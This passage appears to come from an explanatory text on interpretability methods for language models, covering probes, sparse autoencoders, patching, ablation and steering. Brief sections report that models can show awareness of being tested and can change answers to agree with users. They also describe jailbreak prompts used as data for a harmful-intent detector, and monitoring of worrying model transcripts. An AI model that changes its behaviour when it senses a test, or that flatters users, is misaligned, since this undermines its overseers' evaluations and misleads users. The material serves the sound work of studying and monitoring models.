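2. They calculated t for every unit, using a stricter version for some sets. The stricter version compared each target condition with each control condition and kept the lowest t, so a unit had to pass every comparison.
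3. They kept the units that were significant after correction, up to the 1% with the largest differences in either direction.
4. As a control, they chose an equal number of units that responded least to the contrast.
5. They set one group or the other to zero and measured accuracy on 19 to 24 datasets per model, along with two tests of general language ability.

The selection was fairly stable. In ten rounds of repeating it on 90% of the texts and checking the remaining 10%, the difference was significant in at least eight rounds for the simpler version, but in only five to seven for the stricter one.

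The table gives the estimated drops in accuracy across all models and text sets, in the units of a statistical model, not percentage points.

| Ability | Comparison | Estimated drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | selected units zeroed, against the intact model | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Theory of mind | selected units zeroed, against control units zeroed | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
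| Pragmatics | selected units zeroed, against the intact model | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Pragmatics | selected units zeroed, against control units zeroed | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| General language | selected units zeroed, against the intact model | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |

Removing the selected units hurt both abilities more than removing the control units did. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this suggestive evidence of shared machinery. But the values in the second and fourth rows are small compared with those in the first and third, which suggests that zeroing units with no particular response to the contrast caused most of the same damage. The estimated effect on pragmatics was larger than on general language, but the interval for the difference included zero.

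Results also varied by text set, and only the sets about false beliefs and economic games produced a larger effect than the control. The set about deception and irony, which seems closest to pragmatics, did not, and Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling. For some sets, removing the selected units also made the models worse at tracking objects in a story. False-belief stories often require this skill too, since the reader has to remember where an object was and where it is now. "Theory of mind units" may therefore be too specific a name for the selected units.

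Other contrasts have passed stronger tests. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons related to grammatical categories, 1.1% of the model's total. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer. Some of this gap may exist because the chosen neurons are more active than random ones, so disabling them removes more activity.

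Names for such groups can still overstate how specialised the neurons are. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes a study that found "safety neurons" by contrasting activations during generation. Intervening on about 5% of neurons restored 90% of safe behaviour, but the group overlapped significantly with neurons for helpfulness.

Disturbing random units occasionally gives as strong a result as disturbing the selected ones. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) disturbed units chosen by a contrast and compared the model's naming errors with those of people with aphasia. Disturbing random sets of the same size matched the patients' overall results equally well, so the match was not evidence that the contrast had found the units responsible for naming.

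## Probes and feature dictionaries

The contrast methods in the last section test each unit separately, so they can miss a property that a model spreads thinly over hundreds of units. A linear probe combines all the numbers in an activation into one prediction, but it needs labelled examples of a property that someone has already named. A feature dictionary produces a list of directions without needing labelled examples, and people then try to work out what each direction stands for.

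### Training a linear probe

In the IOI prompt, the third name repeats an earlier one. A researcher could use a probe to find where GPT-2 small's activations contain this fact.

1. They write prompts in which the third name is a repeat ("John gave a drink to") and an equal number in which it is new ("Tom gave a drink to"), and label them 1 and 0.
2. They run each prompt and record the residual stream at the third name after a chosen layer, which gives 768 numbers per prompt.
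3. They set some prompts aside for testing, including names that occur nowhere in the rest.
4. They fit a list of 768 weights, w, and a constant, b, to the remaining prompts.
5. They measure the probe's accuracy on the prompts they set aside.
6. They repeat steps 2 to 5 for every layer and plot the accuracies as a curve.

For an activation h, the probe calculates:

probability of label 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

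Suppose h and w have only two coordinates, with h = (1.2, 0.4), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Then w · h + b = 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82, so the probe predicts a repeat. Fitting adjusts w and b to raise the probability of the correct labels. Testing on new prompts matters because a probe with 769 adjustable numbers can memorise a small dataset.

In a hypothetical example, the probe's accuracy might be 50% before the first attention block, 96% after layer 3 and 88% after the last layer. Before the first attention block, the vector contains only the name and its position, so accuracy well above 50% there would mean that the prompts let the probe predict the answer from these alone, perhaps because some names occur only as repeats. The rise suggests that early attention heads compare the name with previous ones. The later fall could mean that the model has partly overwritten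 the information, or now stores it in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

Many studies report the AUC (area under the curve) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Some studies skip fitting a probe and use the difference in means, which is the average activation for label 1 minus the average for label 0.

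### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe's high accuracy on new examples can reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. If an activation identifies the current word, a flexible enough probe can memorise a label for each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring such memorisation with a second set of labels that have no linguistic meaning.

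Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. In the control task, every word gets one random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. "Bark" is a verb in "dogs bark" and a noun in "rough bark", but its control tag might be "adjective" in both. The probe can only get control tags right by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard:

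| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random ones. Its advantage on real tags may therefore come from a greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking the MLP helped, but dropout, which randomly disables units during training, did not help reliably.

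Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may be more accurate on the first layer just because it makes the word easier to identify. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

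Later work questioned the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argued that giving each word a single tag removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging difficult, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so a low selectivity score can't be attributed to the probe alone.

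### Information the model does not use

Even a selective probe may detect information that the model doesn't use, as section 1 explained. Suppose two prompts produce the activations (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and the first coordinate records whether a name is a repeat. A probe can use that coordinate to separate the prompts. But if the next part of the model takes the dot product of the activation with (0, 5), its output is 15 for both. Setting the first coordinate to zero changes the probe's prediction but leaves the output at 15.

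Unused information is likely to be common in a transformer, because whatever an early layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The information may have been useful several layers earlier, or it may be a by-product of another computation.

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses the information a probe detects. It removes the probe's direction from the activations and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. If h is the original activation and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is h − (w · h)w. A change in behaviour is evidence that the model uses the information, although the same direction may also carry other information. If behaviour doesn't change, the evidence against use is weaker, because the model may hold a second copy of the information that the probe did not find.

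### How a sparse autoencoder works

The commonest kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small network with two parts. Its encoder calculates a strength z for each feature, and its decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has coordinates. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used 73,728 features for activations from Gemma 2 2B, which have 2,304 coordinates. About 80 to 320 features were active at a time. Researchers call this number L0.

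Training runs the model on a large collection of text and reduces the following quantity:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The penalty uses the features' strengths rather than the number of active features because that number doesn't change when a strength changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Developers fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, without making anything sparser.

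This invented example decomposes an activation at "to" in the IOI prompt, with the decoder's constant set to zero:

| Part | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature "a name comes next" | 2.5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (1.5, 2.0, 0) |
| Feature "someone is giving something" | 1.4 | (1, 0, 0) | (1.4, 0, 0) |
| Reconstruction (sum of the features) | | | (2.9, 2.0, 0) |
| Error term | | | (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) |
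| Original activation | | | (3.0, 2.2, 0.1) |

Here L0 is 2 and the squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. The error is small, but the third coordinate appears only in the error, so describing this activation by its two features omits a coordinate that a later layer might depend on.

The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. For a single feature with true strength a, training minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2. With a = 2.5 and λ = 0.4, the SAE's estimate is 2.3. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage by limiting the number of active features in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, with k often between 32 and 150. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and leaves any strength above it unchanged. Another problem is dead features, which almost never activate. According to Barez and colleagues, they can make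 up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary.

### Reading a feature page

Like an entry in a neuron catalogue, a feature's page on Neuronpedia shows the passages that activate it most, a label based on them, and output tokens. It also shows how often the feature activates. The label is a guess and may fit only the strongest activations. For example, a feature labelled "living rooms" might also activate weakly on offices and gardens.

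Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind noted in 2025 that when someone types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, the features that activate often don't match a crisp explanation. As with neurons, weak activations seem especially hard to interpret.

Tens of thousands of labels are too many to check by hand, so researchers usually have a language model score them. In detection scoring, the model uses a label to predict which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, researchers mark certain tokens in the passages, and the model predicts whether those are the tokens that activated the feature.

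Averaging such scores over all features can mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most of a dictionary's features each detect one pair of adjacent tokens, while a few uninterpretable features, active all the time, do the reconstruction. The average score would be excellent, but the features active on any sentence would mostly be the uninterpretable ones. They recommend also weighting each score by how often the feature activates.

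### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes an activation at one place in the model. Two related kinds of dictionary describe more than one place.

A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so its features describe a step of the computation as well as the result. For example, an SAE trained on the output could show that it contains a "basketball" feature, while a transcoder feature would also show what in the input makes the block write "basketball". The attribution graphs in the section on circuits are based on cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers.

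A crosscoder learns one shared set of features from the activations of several layers, and each feature has a separate direction in each layer. It can show that a feature persists through ten layers, whereas ten SAEs, each trained on one layer, might list it ten times. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models at once, such as a model before and after fine-tuning, to see which features the models share.

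### Splitting, absorption and chance

The features in a dictionary depend partly on choices unrelated to the model, such as the dictionary's size. A single feature in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "bank" feature that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. This split is helpful, but others only separate trivial variations in wording. There may be no size at which the features match the model's concepts.

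Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1), so that its activation on "short" is (1, 1). An SAE with those two features would need to activate both at a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. It could instead give its "short" feature the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a strength of 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good, only one feature is active, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second solution.

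A "starts with S" feature can activate on "sun" and "salt" but not on "short". Its page would still look convincing, because it shows the words that activate the feature but not the ones the feature misses. Researchers can find these gaps by training a linear probe for the same property and looking for words that produce a strong response from the probe but not from the feature.

The features in a dictionary also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, retrained SAEs and changed only the random starting weights. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. Features also differed between runs in three models and several SAE designs, and TopK SAEs were more affected than the older ReLU kind. Barez and colleagues add that frequent,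 clear features tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary more. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. If a dictionary has no feature for deception, for example, this is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

### Dictionaries against plain probes

Nobody knows a model's true features, so researchers can't compare a dictionary with them. Several groups have instead tested whether dictionaries help with practical tasks.

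In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes/no classification datasets, on subjects from front-page headlines to logical entailment. They ran activations from Gemma 2 9B through existing sparse autoencoders, selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two labels, and trained a probe on those features. For comparison, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the raw activations.

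If researchers try enough SAEs, one would beat the ordinary methods on some test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used separate validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. They chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test score.

They had expected SAEs to help mainly in harder conditions, where a short list of meaningful features might keep a probe from picking up irrelevant patterns. They trained probes on as few as two examples, made one label much rarer than the other, and randomly flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

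In another test, the researchers changed the type of text, for example by translating it, and plain logistic regression generalised better than the SAE probes. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the SAE probe used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model ranked most relevant raised the AUC by 0.024, so irrelevant features account for some of the weaker generalisation. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the project, describes early results that looked promising for SAEs but disappeared whenever the researchers found a stronger baseline.

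Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose one task with clear practical value, detecting when a user intends harm. The training data combined harmful and harmless requests with several jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It also included harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as counting its words. The main test used different datasets, new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

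A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and more than 0.999 on the main test. The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features fitted the training data well but generalised less well than the plain probe, contrary to what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

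Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, which use every feature. These probes scored 0.002 lower on ordinary test data than probes trained on the original activations, and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the main test. Some of the information needed for generalisation was therefore in the error term, and no choice of features could have recovered it.

The team offered several explanations. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal dictionary would work poorly. The SAEs might lack the right features or represent them badly. Misleading patterns might also have their own features, so a short list of features could still include them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but along with other negative results from that period, it led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

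### Dictionaries against simple steering methods

Researchers can also steer a model with a feature's direction, as in MURANO's California example. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on detection and steering. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, it used 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing SAE features. The other methods learned each concept from 144 examples, many written by a language model.

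In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which a low score in any category pulls down sharply. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 1.2, while scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

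Asking the model to include a concept was the most effective way to steer it, followed by fine-tuning. The difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, and it outperformed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at both detection and steering.

The steering test measures a feature's label as well as its direction. If the label describes what activates a feature but not what the feature makes the model write, steering towards the label will fail even if the feature has a clear effect. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled SAE features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag but not in others, and kept up to 50 top matches per forum. They also filtered for features likely to affect the output, though this helped only modestly.

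On several forums, the relabelled features came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. They still did worse than prompting. Poor labels could plausibly explain much of the original result, but the two tests differ in other ways. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that the dictionary captured best, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled theirs. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because the topics were simpler. Matching features to tags also requires labelled text, so this version loses an SAE's main advantage over a probe.

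### Dictionaries for random networks

The dead-salmon study in the last section recommends repeating an analysis on a randomised copy of the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on SAEs for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on copies with random weights, then scored the labels of 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing. The scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. As a control, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, which lowered the scores to near chance.

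Most features in the random models activated on one or a few specific tokens, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected of more abstract features. A random network still passes on the identity of each token, and a feature that detects "the" is easy to label correctly. The label scores were accurate, but they did not measure whether the features reflected anything the model had learned.

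Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and put the randomness into the dictionary. One baseline fixed the feature directions at random values, another fixed the encoder, and a third allowed the directions to move only slightly from random starting points. These baselines came close to normal SAEs on four standard measures:

| Measure | Normal SAE | Frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the activations that the SAE reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
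| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third baseline is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but a direction can do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a target orthogonal to its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The baseline could therefore have learned a good deal in training. Even so, if restricted and normal dictionaries score almost the same on these measures, a high score is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured the model's features.

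Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations so that they knew the true features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from a set of 3,200, in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The test is demanding because so many features are active at once in 100 dimensions, but TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. In that same setting, another design recovered 3 of the 3,200, although its reconstruction score was similar to those of the other designs.

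### Finding properties nobody labelled

Those who still use dictionaries point out that most of these tests start from a property someone has already named, which should favor probes. Smith and colleagues found SAEs useful for finding flaws in their data. A question mark feature was among those that best separated their harmful requests from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the probes, so the SAE contributed to the plain probe's excellent result. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with probes alone.

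Without using an SAE, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws by running a trained probe over ordinary text and reading the passages it scored highest. This method takes fewer resources than using an SAE to find out what a probe has picked up. But it requires labelled examples of a contrast, which an investigator with only a strange transcript doesn't have.

*Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers collect transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and examine the active features, which have included ones for distress and awareness of being tested. They can then use those features as probes on other transcripts. The main difficulty is that even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words.

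One experimental remedy is to average the residual stream over a whole turn of the conversation and train an SAE on the averages. In one example, an assistant wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the turn-averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model rated the turn-averaged description more complete than the ordinary one 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time from the turn-averaged features, compared with 95% from the ordinary ones. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

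Newer designs also fix some of the faults. Matryoshka SAEs train smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one. Each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages it to keep general features such as "starts with S". Smith and colleagues consider this substantial progress on absorption, although Matryoshka was among the designs that recovered only 7–9% of the artificial features.

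Features that are active on more than about a tenth of tokens are often unreadable, so Smith and colleagues changed the sparsity penalty to discourage them. The usual penalty on the number of active features depends only on their average activation rate, so it treats two features with rates of 1% and 19% the same as two features with rates of 10%. The new penalty uses the sum of the squared rates, which is larger for the first pair (0.01² + 0.19² ≈ 0.036) than for the second (0.10² + 0.10² = 0.020). This change removed most of the very frequent features but made the reconstruction slightly worse.

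When researchers can already name the property they are looking for, the evidence favours starting with a probe. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from the Google DeepMind team, recommends trying simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and adding complexity only if they fail. A dictionary is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. If one of its features suggests a property, such as awareness of being tested, researchers can write labelled examples and train a probe to check for it. Using the feature as the detector is quicker, but absorption may stop it from activating on some of the cases that matter.

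## Patching, ablation and steering

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe detects, researchers change activations and measure the effect on the output. The three main ways to do this are activation patching, ablation and steering.

### Activation patching on the IOI prompt

Patching needs two prompts that differ in a known way. For example, the clean prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupt prompt changes the third name to "Mary", which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John".

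1. The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores its activations.
2. They run the corrupt prompt and record the logit difference, still calculated as "Mary" minus "John".
3. They run the corrupt prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored clean value, such as the output of one attention head at "to".
4. Later layers compute from the replaced value, and the researcher records the new logit difference.
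5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 for other heads, layers or positions.

The result is usually a recovered fraction:

recovered fraction = (patched − corrupt) ÷ (clean − corrupt)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.3 on the corrupt prompt and −1.6 after the patch. The fraction is (−1.6 + 3.3) ÷ (3.5 + 3.3) = 1.7 ÷ 6.8 = 0.25, so this head's output restores a quarter of the gap. A fraction of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean result. Values below 0 or above 1 are also possible.

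Patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the clean and corrupt prompts. For example, a component that detects that a name should come next does the same thing in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. The choice of corrupt prompt therefore determines which components an experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several options for IOI, and the table adapts them to the clean prompt above.

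| Names in the corrupt prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … Mary | John, named second | the right name and its place |
| John, Mary … Mary | John, named first | the right name, but not its place |
| John, Mary … John | Mary, named second | the place of the right name, but not the name |
| Mary, John … Tom | none | whether any name occurs twice |

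They recommend small differences for exploring and more varied ones for confirming a hypothesis.

### Two directions and single routes

The procedure above copies clean activations into a corrupt run, which is called denoising. Noising does the opposite and copies corrupt activations into a clean run. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two can give different answers about the same component. Suppose component C produces the answer from components A and B:

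| How C works | Denoise A alone | Noise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | no effect, because B is still corrupt | breaks the behaviour |
| C needs either A or B | restores the behaviour | no effect, because B still works |

Someone who only denoises would miss A in the first case, and someone who only noises would miss it in the second.

Sufficiency has a narrower meaning here than in section 1, where every other component was disabled. In denoising, the rest of the model still runs and lacks only what differs between the prompts. The patched activation also contains the results of everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, although the neuron depends on the head. *Causality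 is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling such a component "the" mechanism, because another component might restore the behaviour just as well.

Ordinary patching also doesn't show which route an effect takes. If patching head A changes the answer, A might act through head B. It might instead act on the output directly, while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal. Path patching separates these cases by letting the change reach only one receiver. Makou and colleagues describe how MURANO does this:

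1. It stores the activations from a base prompt and a source prompt.
2. It runs the base prompt with the sender's output taken from the source prompt and all other heads' outputs frozen at their base values. It records what arrives at the receiver.
3. It gives the receiver this value in a run on the base prompt and measures the output.

Suppose replacing A's output everywhere lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.5, while passing the change only to B lowers it to 2.8. The route through B then accounts for 0.7 of the 1.0 drop, if the routes don't interact. By default, MURANO leaves the MLP blocks unfrozen in the second step, so part of the change may travel through them. An optional setting freezes them too, which isolates the direct connection.

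### What to put in place of an ablated activation

An ablation has to replace the component's output with something, and each common choice has a weakness.

| Ablation | Replacement | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | the component may never output anything close to zero |
| Mean | the average over a dataset | the average may not resemble any real output |
| Resampled | the component's output on another input | the value is real, but may not fit the rest of the run |

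For example, a head might write 5.5 in some direction when a name occurs twice and 4.5 when it doesn't. Only the difference of 1.0 matters for the task. Zero ablation also removes the constant part, which later layers may rely on, so the head could look far more important to the task than it is. Mean ablation writes 5.0, which keeps the constant part and removes the information about the name. But if a head writes (1, 0) for one kind of input and (0, 1) for another, the mean is (0.5, 0.5), which later layers may never have received.

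Resampling is the same as noising when the other input is a corrupt prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer it because it changes chosen properties and tends to keep activations closer to their normal range. Resampling can still create a state in which one head outputs information about "Mary" while the others output information about "John".

The problem also arises when researchers replace only part of an activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of activations that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They also tested three common methods on real models: adding a difference of means, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a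 learned subspace. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other.

Such a departure doesn't change the output if the direction in which the activation has moved doesn't affect later layers. But the choice of ablation can affect conclusions. Seth and colleagues cite evidence that changing it can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for models that score answers, includes a patching tool that accounts for these departures, and recommends consulting it when interpreting zero ablation.

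### Why an ablation may show no effect

A component may matter even when ablating it barely changes the output, because other components can make up for its absence, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do (Section 1). *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated during factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units and so would give a model an obvious reason to learn backups.

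To measure this self-repair, researchers compare a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit after ablation. If a head adds 1.0 directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3, later components have made up for 70% of the loss, which is roughly the share that Heimersheim and Nanda quote from McGrath and colleagues. Someone who looked only at the ablation would underestimate the head's direct contribution by the same 70%.

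*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this comparison to individual heads, using resampled ablation on ordinary text. It averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect, to avoid measuring noise. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect. Ablating an important component will therefore often still have some effect, though a weak one.

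Self-repair can happen without a dedicated backup. Some heads normally lower a name's score after earlier heads have raised it. If an ablation removes the earlier heads' contribution, these heads lower the score less because there is less to counteract. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how much each later component's contribution changed after an ablation in the IOI task, and attributed 39% of the self-repair to two such heads.

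Attention heads that work against the right answer also make a circuit harder to score. Ablating them improves performance, so a proposed circuit that leaves them out can appear to recover all of the model's behaviour, or more, even if it is missing several components that support the right answer.

Researchers can ablate several components suspected of substituting for one another together, or compare each component's direct contribution with its ablation effect. A resampled ablation may also show no effect simply because the two inputs don't differ in the property that the component handles.

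### Steering and the truth direction

Patching takes its replacement from one particular run. Steering usually adds the same vector on every input, often while the model is writing. The simplest choice is the difference of means, which the last section mentioned as an alternative to a fitted probe:

v = mean activation on class 1 − mean activation on class 0

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. If the averages are (2.0, 1.0) for class 1 and (0.5, 0.8) for class 0, then v = (1.5, 0.2). Adding v with α = 1 moves an average member of class 0 to the average of class 1.

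Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked in LLaMA-2 models for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They first used patching to find where to look. Their prompt gave two labelled examples and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second version replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", making the statement true. They copied the residual stream from the true version into the false one, one layer and position at a time, and measured how strongly the model favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE".

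Three groups of activations had an effect. The first, at the city's name, probably represented the city. The second, at the end of the prompt, already contained the answer. The third was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark thought this third group might represent whether the whole statement was true, so they looked for the direction there.

A direction that separates true from false statements might only reflect how probable the text is. Truth and probability were closely correlated (r = 0.85) for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", but the correlation was −0.63 for negated statements, because the model gives "France" the highest probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Training on both kinds of statement therefore helps to remove the influence of probability and of other properties, such as a close association between a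 city and its country.

Marks and Tegmark preferred the difference of means to logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe. If truth overlaps with another property in the activations, logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce interference. This can improve classification on similar data, but the tilted direction may no longer be the one the model uses. The two probes classified statements about equally well, but the difference of means had more effect on the output.

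In 2026, Makou and colleagues used MURANO to reproduce part of the study. They took LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the last token of statements about cities and their negations, and calculated the difference of means. They then added this difference to the activations for false statements, or subtracted it from those for true ones, at the two positions around the final full stop in layers 8 to 14. The test statements were about the meanings of Spanish words rather than cities.

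An intervention's score is the share of the original gap between true and false statements that it closes. If P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) averages −0.4 on false statements and 0.6 on true ones, the gap is 1.0, and an intervention that raises the average for false statements to 0.48 closes 88% of it.

| Intervention | Marks and Tegmark | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
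| Subtract it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The probe accuracies matched less closely than the intervention result. They differed by up to 10.53 percentage points across 24 combinations of probe, training data and test data, so small differences between probes deserve little weight. The new software closely reproduced the intervention result, but both studies used the same model and kinds of statement, so the match doesn't show that the direction represents truth in general.

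More recent work suggests that a direction that detects truth across many datasets may not be good for steering a model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B and trained probes on five kinds of truth, such as empirical, logical and fictional. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but was close to chance at detecting when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so a general direction exists. However, steering with it made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering with a direction specific to one subject raised the model's confidence in correct answers.

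### Which features change behaviour

Dictionary features show the same mismatch between detecting and steering. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features that both activated on "green" in a question about the colour of grass and promoted tokens related to green. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature's connections to later features mostly concerned hexadecimal colour codes. When the question asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

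To test whether such connections help predict steering, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features using different information. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
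|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Passages and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

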